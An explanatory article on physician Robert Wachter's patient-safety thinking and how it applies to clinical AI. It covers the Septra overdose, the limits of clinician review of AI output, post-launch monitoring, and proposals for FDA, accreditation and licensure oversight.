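# Robert Wachter on Patient Safety and the Regulation of Clinical AI

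## Medical error and the systems approach: what Wachter brought to AI

Robert Wachter is an American physician who chairs the Department of Medicine at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). He has spent much of his career on patient safety, the study and prevention of harm caused by medical care. More recently he has applied that work to generative AI, software that produces text or other content, such as the large language models behind chatbots. His book *A Giant Leap* (2026) is his fullest treatment of the subject. He has never published a single framework for governing AI in medicine, so readers have to assemble his position from books, papers and interviews. Some of its more specific parts come from texts he co-wrote.

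Wachter came to patient safety indirectly, as he described in Lean Blog's *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015). He majored in political science, trained in internal medicine and took a fellowship in health policy at Stanford. In 1996, while running the medical service at an academic hospital in San Francisco, he published an article with Lee Goldman that coined the word "hospitalist" for a doctor who specialises in caring for hospital patients. The specialty grew quickly, and Wachter worried that people saw it mainly as a way to save money. In 1999 his first research fellow, Kaveh Shojania, arrived from a Harvard hospital and said he wanted to study patient safety, and Wachter asked him what that was. Wachter later wrote *Internal Bleeding*, about medical mistakes, and a textbook, *Understanding Patient Safety*.

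### From careless people to faulty systems

Shojania's timing was good. Late in 1999 the Institute of Medicine, now the National Academy of Medicine, published *To Err Is Human*. The report estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year in American hospitals. It blamed the errors mainly on how hospitals organised their work, and much less on careless doctors and nurses.

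The number has been disputed ever since, and some later estimates run to 200,000 or 300,000. When Lean Blog's interviewer asked Wachter which one he believed, he said he wasn't sure but chose the old figures. They drew on the Harvard Medical Practice Study, whose researchers had reviewed tens of thousands of patients' charts in detail. He thought the methods behind the larger numbers were less robust, and he suspected that people find more harm when they look harder for it. He doubted that the choice mattered much for policy, because the toll is high enough to warrant more attention than it gets, whether it equals one jumbo jet a day or three.

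The shift in focus from people to systems owed a lot to the British psychologist James Reason and his "Swiss-cheese model" of accidents. A hospital puts several defences between a mistake and a patient: a pharmacist reads the prescription, a nurse checks the label, and software warns of a bad combination. Every defence has holes. Most mistakes get through one defence and stop at the next, but a patient is harmed when the holes happen to line up. On this view, punishing whoever was at the last defence achieves little, because the holes remain.

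Two routines follow from the model. In incident reporting, staff write up errors and near misses, even those that hurt nobody, because a near miss exposes the same holes as a disaster. In root-cause analysis, a team investigates a serious event by interviewing the people involved, reconstructing the sequence, and asking at each step what made the wrong action easy or the right one hard. The team then recommends changes to the work. Neither routine works if staff expect to be punished for talking, which was one reason the early movement insisted on "no blame". The insistence was also tactical, according to Wachter. Physicians think of malpractice suits when they hear the word "error", and he believes they would never have joined a movement that began by blaming individuals.

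By 2009 he thought the slogan was no longer useful in some cases. In *Balancing "no blame" with accountability in patient safety* (2009), Wachter and Peter Pronovost, a patient-safety researcher at Johns Hopkins, argued for penalties when clinicians repeatedly ignore established safety rules. Their main example was hand washing. In a post about the paper, The Health Care Blog's *Physician Accountability for Violation of Safety Rules* (2009), Wachter put compliance at most hospitals between 30% and 70%. He reported that managers everywhere told him they were "trying to fix the system", though he could see gel dispensers every two feet. He wrote that his own hospital would suspend him for failing to sign his discharge dictations, but that he could go five years without cleaning his hands and face no consequences.

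Wachter and Pronovost valued "no blame" only as a means to safer care, and they thought it was unsuitable for some mature safety practices. They proposed penalties, mostly suspension of the right to practise in the hospital, alongside the no-blame approach to ordinary error, as Infection Control Today's *Preventing Medical Errors* reported. They also argued that if doctors excused every lapse as a systems problem, regulators and legislatures would conclude that the profession was protecting its own and would impose cruder measures.

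Wachter acknowledged that the idea of drawing a line was not new. "Just culture", a policy associated with David Marx, excuses honest error so that people will report it, and holds them accountable for reckless conduct. Reason's own procedure for telling the two apart includes asking whether a similarly trained colleague would have done the same thing in the same circumstances. Wachter and Pronovost added the complaint that hospitals had the concept but did not enforce it. Wachter wrote that neither of them had found a single hospital with meaningful penalties for habitual offenders.

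### The Septra overdose

Reason's question about the similarly trained colleague is a useful one to carry into the case at the centre of Wachter's next book, *The Digital Doctor* (2015). In 2013 a 16-year-old boy with a rare genetic disease came into UCSF's children's hospital for a routine colonoscopy. He regularly took an antibiotic called Septra, one tablet twice a day. That evening he swallowed about 38½ tablets. (Wachter usually rounds this to 39.)

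The error began on the order screen. According to Salber, in *Wachter's Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT*, a pharmacist had asked the resident, a doctor in training, to change her first order so that the dose came to 160 milligrams, which is one tablet. She typed the right number, 160, but the screen was set to milligrams per kilogram of body weight, the unit of her original order, so the computer multiplied 160 by the boy's weight. That made the order one tablet per kilogram, so the total of 38½ tablets implies that the boy weighed about 38½ kilograms. Wachter regards the resident's slip as the least interesting part of the story, since such slips will always happen and the hospital had several defences against them.

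The first was an alert that the resident was ordering an overdose. She clicked past it, and the pharmacist clicked past a second one. Wachter explains in *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?* why this was less careless than it sounds. UCSF's doctors were receiving 30,000 such pop-ups a month and its pharmacists 160,000. People who see that many mostly pointless warnings stop reading them, so each needless alert makes the next necessary one less likely to work. The pharmacist was also sharing a room the size of a Winnebago with three colleagues, and he could tell himself that a doctor he trusted must be following some new protocol.

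The order then went to the dispensary. Wachter told Lean Blog that in earlier years a technician would have started pouring tablets from a jar, then stopped about halfway through and tapped the pharmacist on the shoulder. UCSF had replaced that technician with a $7 million robot, which counted out the tablets as instructed.

That left the nurse, who had worked at the hospital for ten months and was covering an unfamiliar floor that night. The dose struck her as odd. The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor’s office* (2016) recounts that she thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy, and wondered whether the boy might be in a research programme. She did not want to look foolish, and she knew that a doctor and a pharmacist had both approved the order. She also believed that the bar-code scanner would settle the matter, and when she scanned the first tablet, the system showed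 that 38 more were needed.

Wachter had studied medication errors for years but says he had not understood until this case what a bar-code check does at the bedside. It compares the drug in the nurse's hand with the order, so if the order is wrong, the check enforces the mistake. Hours later the boy had a major seizure and stopped breathing. He survived but spent about an extra week in intensive care.

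Wachter calls the case "computerized Swiss cheese", and counts five or six chances to catch the error. That count overstates the hospital's protection a little, because the layers in Reason's model protect best when they fail independently, and here they did not. The robot and the bar-code reader both treated the order as correct, so neither could have detected an error in it. The nurse set aside her own doubt because she assumed that the earlier layers had worked. Once the two alerts had gone unread, the only remaining defence was somebody's sense that 39 tablets is absurd, and every automated step gave that person another reason to ignore it. Wachter explained to The World that people have grown accustomed to computers "being righter than we are" and so defer to them. He has the same worry about clinicians who check the output of AI.

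UCSF handled blame as a just culture should, and fired nobody. The staff involved, the boy and his mother all agreed to let Wachter tell the story, and the hospital made it public because it had learned that others were seeing similar errors as they installed similar systems. It is hard to find anyone in the sequence who fails Reason's test, because a colleague with the same training, pop-ups and bar-code reader might well have done the same. That is a good reason to concentrate on improving the order screen and the alerts.

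### What electronic records taught him

The Septra case disturbed Wachter partly because he had been waiting for computers to prevent such errors. In AHRQ PSNet's *New Insights on Safety and Health IT*, an interview from the year *The Digital Doctor* came out, he recalled many root-cause analyses in which somebody had said that things would be better "if we just had computers". The federal government then put about $30 billion into electronic health records (EHRs), the software in which hospitals and clinics keep patients' charts and enter orders. By Wachter's estimate, the share of hospitals and doctors' offices working digitally rose from 10% in 2008 to over 70% in 2015.

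The software changed the work around it in ways that almost nobody had planned for. Once doctors could see scans on their own screens, they stopped walking down to radiology and talking with the radiologists. A worried nurse could no longer tap a doctor on the shoulder, because the doctor was typing two floors away. Insurers and quality departments used the software to make doctors fill in more boxes during visits. Hospitals opened portals where patients could read their test results but got no help understanding them except a button for messaging the doctor, so doctors finished a day in clinic to find a hundred messages waiting.

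Harm of this sort is hard to count. Wachter cited a study of about 100,000 reported medication errors that attributed 6% of them to technology, and he thought the figure was too low. If a doctor misses a warning because 57 others came up the same day, the person filing the report may well blame the doctor. He ranks technology among the top two or three causes of harm in hospitals and also among the top two or three remedies. He has never argued for going back to paper, and he said in 2015 that he would not go to a hospital without electronic records and bar codes. But his evidence for a net benefit is general, and a single overdose can't show whether technology does more good than harm.

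Wachter explains the disappointment through an idea from economics, the "productivity paradox". An industry buys a new technology, expects an immediate gain and sees none. The gain arrives five, ten or fifteen years later, mostly because people have by then reorganised their work around the tool. Wachter took this idea from Andrew McAfee, an MIT researcher who had studied how other industries went digital, and he still relies on it. In a March 2026 interview with Tradeoffs, a health-policy podcast, he described the early EHRs as "big digital storage cabinets" from which hospitals had expected clinical intelligence. Two months later, in KFF's *AI* (2026), he said he had mistaken the EHR for the solution when it was only the foundation. Generative AI seemed to him the first tool that could make use of the stored records, since it can read a doctor's free-text notes. He expects it to need the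 same long reorganisation of work before it brings gains.

In the same period, Wachter came to favor testing medical software thoroughly with its users before release. In UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015), he said that Boeing engineers had told him they would never release a cockpit before pilots had spent thousands of hours testing it while the designers watched, and that he had found nothing comparable among medical software companies. He defended the government's $30 billion as the only way to get a stalled market moving, but thought its rules had gone much too far into how the software should work and had produced a great deal of box-ticking. He wanted government to confine itself to problems the market would not fix, such as privacy and getting rival systems to exchange records.

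### How much safer did care become?

The patient-safety movement's record on earlier problems matters if it is to guide AI. In 2015 Wachter said that care had improved, but not enough. The evidence of improvement was fairly good for harms that hospitals know how to measure, such as certain infections and medication errors, but he said nobody had any idea how much harm diagnostic errors caused. Fixes also kept creating new hazards. When hospitals shortened the shifts of exhausted residents, doctors had to hand patients over to one another much more often, and UCSF went through a chaotic year or two before it organised those handovers properly.

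In *Patient Safety in the Era of AI*, a commentary published by the National Academy of Medicine in July 2026, Laura Adams and colleagues describe real successes in surgery and infection control but call progress uneven, with the gains concentrated in "pockets of excellence". They judge that the overall rate of harm has changed little. They cite a federal inspectors' report which found that a quarter of Medicare patients in hospital suffered harm in October 2018, almost twenty years after *To Err Is Human*. One month's figure cannot show a trend, and this one includes harm that better care would not have prevented, but it is still very large.

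Adams and colleagues also compared the national safety strategies of six other countries, including the UK, Australia and Canada, with frameworks from the OECD and the World Health Organization. The strategies included continuous learning and just culture, but the countries had not put either into practice consistently or at scale. This finding does not cover American hospitals, but it agrees with what Wachter and Pronovost complained of in the United States in 2009. Together they suggest that the movement has been better at explaining accidents than at changing institutions.

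Wachter would probably accept that. He told Lean Blog that the field had embraced systems thinking and then been "a little bit fuzzy" about what to do next. He blames much of the trouble on money, because until a few years before that interview Medicare had paid the best and the worst hospital in the country the same. He was still making this point in 2026, when he compared UCSF with the Atlanta Braves, where his son works. The Braves have about 20 data analysts on a staff of 500. Until a couple of years ago, UCSF had roughly the same number among some 30,000 people. He described a hospital's accountability for delivering perfect care as "a little wimpy" next to a team's accountability for winning. His criticism extends to UCSF's patient safety committee, which he chaired for years. The committee ordered fixes after serious errors, but he told KFF that it did "not very often" go back a year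 later to see whether a fix was still working.

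## Checking AI's work: clinicians and monitoring after launch

In January 2024 the Lucian Leape Institute, a patient-safety think tank, convened a panel of experts to consider how generative AI would affect patient safety. Wachter co-chaired it with Kaveh Shojania, the former research fellow who had introduced him to patient safety. The institute's *Patient Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) presents the whole panel's conclusions. Wachter was willing to put his name to them, but he might have written something different alone. Besides safety researchers and hospital leaders, the panel included executives from Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon Web Services and Abridge, a company that sells AI scribes (tools that record a visit and draft the clinician's note).

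### Three uses and their hazards

The panel chose three uses of generative AI that it expected to become common within a few years. One was documentation, in which the software drafts notes and replies to patients, summarises charts and reconciles lists of medicines. The panel called this a "relatively easy win" because it would free clinicians from clerical work. But it warned that hospitals might fill the time saved with more patients. It also noted that AI scribes leave out the small talk about grandchildren that helps a doctor to know a patient, and cannot pick up body language or tone of voice.

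Clinical decision support software suggests diagnoses, tests or treatments, and the clinician decides. Older versions had changed clinicians' behaviour disappointingly little. The panel worried that generative tools would repeat mistakes already in the record, do worse for groups that are scarce in the training data, and give no clear account of their reasoning. It also wondered whether doctors would tolerate bad suggestions for the sake of good ones, since their refusal to do so had doomed many diagnostic programs in the 1970s and 1980s. These tools are also hard to test. Researchers can score a sepsis predictor against an accepted definition of sepsis, but to score a tool that suggests diagnoses for cough and fatigue, they have to consider every possible cause.

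The third use was chatbots that answer patients' questions. The panel's most concrete fear was a badly set threshold for escalating a case to urgent care. If a chatbot is too slow to send someone with fever and shortness of breath to the emergency department, that patient may get care too late. Panelists also feared harmful advice and a loss of trust between patients and doctors.

The panel recommended that hospitals tell patients about any AI they deal with and let them refuse it without getting worse care. It also recommended training clinicians, testing AI in real clinical settings, continuing to evaluate it after launch, and having governance committees that include patients, safety staff and the clinicians who use the tools. For diagnosis and treatment, it advised a conservative approach with firm limits. Because there would be tens of thousands of algorithms, the panel expected that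 what happens inside hospitals and patients' homes would matter more than anything regulators do.

### The clinician as a check

Most of these plans depend on a "human in the loop", a clinician who must review the AI's output before it affects a patient. The panel thought this review might be "a surprisingly weak layer of protection" and called it unreliable as the only one. In the Swiss-cheese model, the clinician is another layer of protection that can miss errors.

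The main weakness of relying on clinicians to check AI is automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that is usually right. People are poor at watching passively for rare events, and errors become rarer as the machine improves. Michelle Mello, a health-law scholar at Stanford, described a version of this problem to Wachter, as he recalled in Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026). In her example, an AI goes wrong after being right 20 times in a row, by which point the physician has learned to trust it.

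Researchers from MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory tested how well such a check works. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, they asked 20 practising primary care physicians to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to fictitious patients. Four of the drafts contained significant errors. One misspelt a drug name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one missed urgent signs of a blood clot, and one dismissed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening emergency, as a stomach bug. At least 65% of the physicians missed each error, and between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft unedited. Only one physician corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

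Raj Ratwani, who directs MedStar's centre for human factors, says 75% of physicians miss the error in such simulations. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026), he told an audience that the point was not to catch doctors out, because humans are bad at vigilance. Twenty physicians from one region are a small sample, and a miss rate doesn't measure how many mistakes the same people would make when writing their own replies. But more than a fifth of these drafts were faulty, and if real drafts are better than that, physicians will probably be more complacent about checking them.

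Clinicians in ordinary practice may also ignore the drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined audit logs from a New York health system and found that 75 health professionals used the drafts only 19.4% of the time. Such low use limits the danger from bad drafts, but it also undercuts the promised time savings, since somebody still has to read them.

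The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows more clearly how far AI can mislead experts. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside what they believed were an AI's suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

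### Can hospitals make the check stronger?

The Lucian Leape panel suggested several improvements. The AI could display a confidence level for each output, perhaps by colour. Hospitals could track how often clinicians edit the drafts and nudge those who rarely do. They could copy American airport security, which occasionally shows screeners images of guns and bombs to keep them alert. They could also ask clinicians to commit to an opinion before seeing the AI's output. The panel said these ideas needed research, and the research since then has not been very encouraging.

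A randomised trial from November 2026 tested asking clinicians for their own view before showing them an AI's answer. In the trial, which Neely (2026) describes in *A human in the loop is not a control*, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI's help while the researchers cut its reliability in steps from 90% to zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Those who had to form their own view first did no better overall, and in the final block, when the AI was always wrong, they did worse than colleagues who saw its answer first, at 52% against 65%. The trial does not settle the matter, because it was a laboratory task involving a single skill and 38% of the participants were still in training, but it does mean that a hospital shouldn't assume the technique works.

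*When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) summarises two trials in which training and explanations also had disappointing results. In Lahore, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its answers. Those with access to some flawed advice averaged 73.3% on a diagnostic reasoning score, against 84.9% for those whose advice was always accurate. Without an untrained comparison group, the trial can't show whether the course helped, only that it did not fully protect physicians from flawed advice.

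Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 American clinicians cases of acute respiratory failure. Systematically biased AI predictions lowered the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy to 11.3 percentage points below their unaided level. Showing them which parts of the X-ray the model had used did little to reduce this loss.

Unlike the panel's other ideas, planted errors would let a hospital measure how often its own clinicians miss mistakes. Without that measurement, a hospital that relies on review can only guess how much protection it has.

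### Wachter's exchange with Emanuel

Those trials concern clinicians who fail to correct a bad AI. In August 2026 the physician and bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, raised the opposite worry in JAMA. They argued that where AI alone consistently beats humans alone, it also beats the two working together, because the humans overrule its good decisions. Medical Economics quotes them as saying that a human in the loop is "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". Within a week the American Medical Association, which represents doctors and has its own stake in the question, took the other side in a new framework, insisting that doctors remain central to care (Owens 2026, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*).

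Wachter replied to the JAMA essay in a post called "On Straw Men and Doormen". On 2 September he published an answer from Emanuel and Baker-Butler, with his own introduction, in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026). He concedes that, given a curated set of facts, AI will often outperform doctors in diagnosis and management, and that doctors "may sometimes get in the way" when they intervene. He also expects AI eventually to learn to turn a messy real case into an accurate summary of the problem.

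Wachter, however, thinks Emanuel's side is too optimistic about technology and gives too little weight to what physicians contribute beyond choosing a diagnosis and a treatment. His title refers to a hotel that replaces its doorman with an automatic door, then discovers that he did more than open it. Wachter admits that reasonable people can disagree about how much of medicine these other contributions make up and how long they will last.

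So Wachter does not defend review by claiming that doctors always improve the AI's decisions. The panel he co-chaired took a similar position when it told health systems to test, for now, whether each pairing of clinician and AI produces safe results. A proper test would compare the clinician alone, the AI alone and the two together, and the studies cited by the two sides do not make that full comparison.

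Wachter relied on an Oxford study by Bean and colleagues, in which laypeople consulted chatbots about medical cases. The AI did substantially worse at diagnosis when laypeople prompted it than when it received the written clinical vignette. Wachter attributed this to patients usually not knowing which details of a case are important. Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that the participants were describing someone else's symptoms rather than their own, so "the worst headache of my life" could reach the AI as a bad headache.

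That objection seems fair about severity, because a person in agony would probably say so. It is weaker against Wachter's explanation, because a real patient can still leave out a symptom that seems unrelated unless the AI asks about it.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite AMIE, Google's experimental system for medical conversations, as evidence that AI does ask patients questions. Expert physicians compared its interviews with those of doctors. They rated AMIE favourably 97% of the time for drawing out the patient's complaint, compared with 50% for the doctors, and 68% of the time for taking a medication history, compared with 45%. But the patients were actors presenting symptoms they did not have, so this evidence shares some of the weakness that Emanuel and Baker-Butler see in the Oxford study.

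Their best evidence is *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025), a study of 461 real visits to a virtual urgent care clinic run by Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles health system. An AI questioned each patient by structured chat and made recommendations, then a physician saw the patient and made the final ones. According to epocrates' *AI excels in virtual urgent care decision support* (2025), raters judged 77.1% of the AI's recommendations optimal, against 67.1% of the physicians'. The two scored equally in 67.9% of visits, the AI did better in 20.8%, and the physicians did better in about 11%.

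Emanuel and Baker-Butler take this as evidence against keeping a physician in the loop, since the physicians had access to the AI's advice and still did worse. However, the advice was further down the screen, and Zeltzer and colleagues say only that the physicians "may or may not have viewed" it. Caroline Goldzweig, one of the study's senior authors, says in ConsultantLive's *Cedars-Sinai Study Finds AI Tool Could Improve Care* that the "major uncertainty" is whether they scrolled down to it. If many did not, the study mostly compared an AI with unaided doctors and doesn't show how physician review affects the AI's results. K Health, which makes the AI, also funded the work. Physicians did better than the AI in 11% of visits, so a check that kept those improvements and left the rest of the AI's advice alone would outperform both the AI and the physicians.

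Emanuel and Baker-Butler add that doctors misdiagnose about 12 million cases a year, and that people driving cars with automatic safety features kill 70% more people than Waymo's driverless cars would. Wachter has spent decades on misdiagnosis and would hardly deny that ordinary care is dangerous. But neither figure measures what happens when a doctor reviews an AI's decision. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, another reply to the JAMA essay, starts its argument for caution from medicine's long experience with quality improvement, where the standard measures are structure, process and outcome. The three disputed studies graded interviews, diagnoses and recommendations, but did not follow patients to see who got better.

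### After launch

If a hospital can't count on its clinicians to catch every error, it has to monitor the tool itself. The Lucian Leape panel wanted this to begin before launch, with small, closely monitored pilots in the workplace or simulations of the actual work. But a tool that passes these tests may not stay safe, because its accuracy can change after launch. This problem, known as performance drift, can occur when the patients change, new research makes old advice wrong, or the software changes.

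The panel came across an example during its own preparations. In October 2023 someone asked ChatGPT-4 about a man with prostate cancer and Parkinson's disease, and the answer leaned towards radiation with hormone therapy. A couple of months later, the same question produced a list of options without preferring any. The panel took this as a sign of rapid improvement, and perhaps it was. But a hospital that had tested the October version would then have been relying on a version it had never tested.

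Clinicians may not notice when an AI gets worse. In the heart-sound trial, the AI's reliability fell to zero, but only 12.5% of the physicians volunteered that it had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly. Most real drift is slower and smaller, so it ought to be harder to spot.

One of the panel's discussion exercises illustrated monitoring with a fictional health system that had used a decision-support tool for six months. The health system emailed one-minute surveys to a random 5% of regular users, and it tracked unnecessary tests and prescriptions for opioids and broad-spectrum antibiotics. About 60% of the clinicians answered at first, but the rate fell to 30% after eight weeks, as often happens with real staff surveys. The prescribing data would not depend on clinicians answering surveys, but a rise in antibiotic use would not by itself show that the AI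 had caused it.

The panel was less specific about when to correct or withdraw a tool. It told health systems to set their own acceptable thresholds for accuracy and for escalating care, which might differ by tool, specialty and patient population. A threshold is only useful if the hospital acts when a tool falls below it, and without a rule agreed in advance, a hospital can easily keep a popular tool running while a committee investigates. The panel's reasoning implies that a hospital should set the thresholds before launch, retest whenever the vendor updates the model or medical guidelines change, and switch the tool off if it fails.

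Hospitals do not seem to be doing much of this. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after launch. That is a poor sign, but Yesil's conclusion that oversight vanishes when the software goes live is a bit too strong, since researchers may not describe routine monitoring when they write up a new tool.

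### Reporting AI errors

Some hospitals are adapting the incident-reporting systems that the patient-safety movement built to cover problems involving AI. Duke Health, which manages more than 100 algorithms, is introducing a flag that lets staff mark a safety report as involving AI. It has a separate inbox for lesser problems, and reviewers who know AI join the root-cause analysis. MedStar's reporting system has a similar option. Nicoleta Economou, who runs Duke's AI evaluation programme, told Healthcare Innovation that this is needed because an AI can repeat the same error across many patients and clinicians before anyone recognises the pattern.

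Ratwani called MedStar's own version "a weak solution". Staff can only flag an AI error if they know AI was involved, and they will often attribute the problem to something else. Wachter had suspected the same of error reports about electronic records. There may also be many errors to catch. When Ratwani's organisation evaluated AI scribes, it found several errors in each patient encounter, including critical information missing from the draft note. MedStar therefore plans to test its AI tools regularly instead of waiting for complaints.

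### Using AI to monitor AI

Regular testing takes staff, and Wachter knows from his years on UCSF's safety committee how easily hospitals neglect follow-up. The Lucian Leape panel proposed using generative AI for some of that work. It could suggest fixes based on past events and help monitor whether they were still working. By some estimates, safety staff spend more than half their time reading charts. The panel also cited evidence that automated monitoring of patients' records finds more than ten times as many incidents of harm as older methods. That figure covers harm of every kind, and software may not be as good at finding other software's mistakes.

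AI could also monitor other AI. Software can read every note, it doesn't tire, and it can check a tool as carefully a year after launch as on the first day. But UCSF's robot and bar-code scanner didn't tire either, and neither stopped the Septra overdose. If an AI scribe leaves a patient's chest pain out of a note, a monitor that reads only the note won't detect the omission. Two language models trained on much the same text might also make the same mistake about a drug, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

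A monitor therefore needs information that did not come from the tool it checks, such as the recording of the visit, later test results or what happened to the patient. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a tool that compares AI-drafted messages with a set of real responses, which the team developed with health professionals. They used it in a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care physicians. The human replies give the tool an independent standard, though that standard will reflect any bad habits those professionals have.

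Somebody must also check the monitor. The airport method would also work here. Staff could slip known errors into the stream of notes and count how many the monitor catches, then read a random sample of the notes it passed. This relies on human vigilance again, but vigilance is more manageable for a reviewer with 50 notes and an afternoon set aside than for a doctor approving drafts between patients. It would still take money and skilled staff, which a large academic centre like Duke can find, but a small hospital will probably have to rely on testing done elsewhere.

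## Who should oversee clinical AI: the FDA, hospitals and licensing

Wachter wants the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs and medical devices, to do only part of the job of testing medical software for small hospitals. He told KFF in May 2026 that AI built into a machine the government already regulates, such as a defibrillator or a ventilator, clearly needs approval from the FDA or a similar body. But he thinks the agency is poorly suited to overseeing decision support and software that predicts whether a patient will fall, be hospitalized or develop Alzheimer's disease within ten years.

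His reasons are partly practical. A health system may soon run hundreds of AI tools, and the FDA does not have the staff to examine a thousand of them. A tool that worked on the first day may perform worse later. Approval covers the maker's product, but much of the danger depends on the hospital that installs it. The Septra overdose, for example, depended on both the order screen and UCSF's flood of alerts.

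Long-range predictions don't fit this division neatly. A doctor can compare a suggested diagnosis with the patient in front of her, but she can't check a ten-year forecast of Alzheimer's disease. If such a forecast could lead to a risky treatment, the argument for outside approval seems about as strong as it is for a ventilator.

### What the FDA covers now

The FDA reviews AI as "software as a medical device", under rules modelled on those for hardware such as pacemakers. It has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools this way, mostly for narrow tasks, according to *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025). The rules suit a program that reads one kind of scan, because reviewers can measure its accuracy on a fixed set of scans. But a generative model may interpret lab results, suggest a dose and counsel the patient. Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University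 of Pennsylvania, adds that one company may build the model, another fine-tune it and others add plug-ins, leaving nobody clearly accountable.

The FDA does not review much of the software that supports clinical decisions. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises health professionals if they can independently review the basis for the advice and the software meets other conditions. In January 2026, the FDA slightly loosened its reading of the law. It said in revised guidance that it did not intend to enforce the device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

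The exemption depends on whether a doctor could check the software's advice, regardless of whether one does. When software is exempt from federal review on these grounds, the patient's main protection is the clinician's review, which Wachter's panel thought unreliable by itself.

*AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) reported that in April 2026 the FDA had yet to authorise a generative AI model, and attributed this to the exemptions and to companies working hard to keep their products from counting as devices. That changed in June, when UpDoc announced that the FDA had cleared the first software device to use a patient-facing large language model. Oxeon's *Are Doctors Getting Replaced?*, an interview with UpDoc's chief executive, describes the device as cleared to deliver care that used to require a licensed clinician. So the FDA can regulate generative AI as a device when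 the maker defines the task tightly enough, but one clearance does not show that the same process could handle a general-purpose system whose uses nobody has listed in advance.

### Accrediting the hospital

Wachter wants new standards for health systems to cover the tools the FDA can't examine. Health systems would have to show how they make sure all their AI is safe and effective. He did not name a body to run this. His proposal resembles accreditation, in which an outside organization certifies that a hospital's own processes meet a standard. For a sepsis predictor, an accreditor would ask how the hospital chose the tool, whether anyone had tried it on local patients, who monitors its performance and who can switch it off, but would not test the tool itself.

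Two sepsis tools show why local oversight matters. Alon Bergman, a health-policy researcher at Penn, told Penn LDI that the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used predictor, showed that good performance reports from a vendor do not guarantee good performance in a hospital's own patients. The academic handbook chapter *Clinical Domain* describes a more successful case at the Cleveland Clinic, where a newer platform found 46% more sepsis cases than older tools across more than 760,000 patient encounters, with a tenth of the false alerts. The clinic reported those results itself, but it had validated the platform locally before launch and kept monitoring it afterwards. According to the chapter, hospitals more commonly rely on the vendor's figures until worse performance shows up in their own patients.

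In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. They advised hospitals to set up AI governance, assess tools for risk and bias, monitor their quality, train staff and report safety events confidentially. This is close to what Wachter wants and what the Lucian Leape panel recommended. But the guidance was voluntary, so a hospital could ignore it and stay accredited. Wachter's experience with hand washing suggests that even a good rule has little effect when nobody is penalized for breaking it.

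Because accreditors inspect processes, a hospital could meet a mandatory standard with a committee, a policy and a binder of forms, yet still miss a failing tool. Wachter made much the same complaint about the rules for electronic records. Accreditors could avoid some of this problem by asking for results, such as the share of planted errors that clinicians caught or the date the hospital last withdrew a tool.

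### A licence for AI that acts alone

Accreditation relies on a hospital standing between the software and the patient, usually with a clinician reviewing the output. Wachter's most specific proposal, *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, covers agents that "make care determinations independently, without per-case clinician review". Bergman, Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published it in JAMA on 29 April 2026, four months before Wachter's public disagreement with Emanuel. The paper argues that the shortage of clinicians is creating demand for such agents and that existing rules do not suit adaptive, general-purpose systems.

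Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, offer a scale that shows where this category begins. At the lowest level, software gives information or advice. At the next, it prepares an order that a human must authorise case by case. At the levels above that, it carries out the action without such authorisation, first within set bounds and then adaptively. The licence is for AI at these higher levels. Liu and Liu grade each task separately, so the same product can fall into this category for some tasks and not for others.

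Bergman explained the procedure to Penn LDI with the example of a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its physicians:

1. The AI sits standardised exams. It must score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination, and on any relevant specialty boards.
2. It then works in the clinic under supervision, much as a newly qualified doctor does in residency. Human clinicians review its cases, and it must perform adequately over a set number of patients.
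3. If it passes, it receives a licence for a defined scope in that setting. It might take histories and recommend next steps, for instance, but not prescribe without a clinician. It hands over anything serious or outside its scope to a human.
4. The licence expires after a year or two, and renewal depends on continued monitoring.

A new Office of Clinical AI Oversight, inside the federal health department, would issue the licences. Congress would have to create the office, and developers' fees would pay for it. Its certification would bind the states, which would keep control of matters such as supervision, enforcement and insurance coverage. The hospital or clinic would still have to validate the AI on its own patients, report adverse events and retire the tool when necessary.

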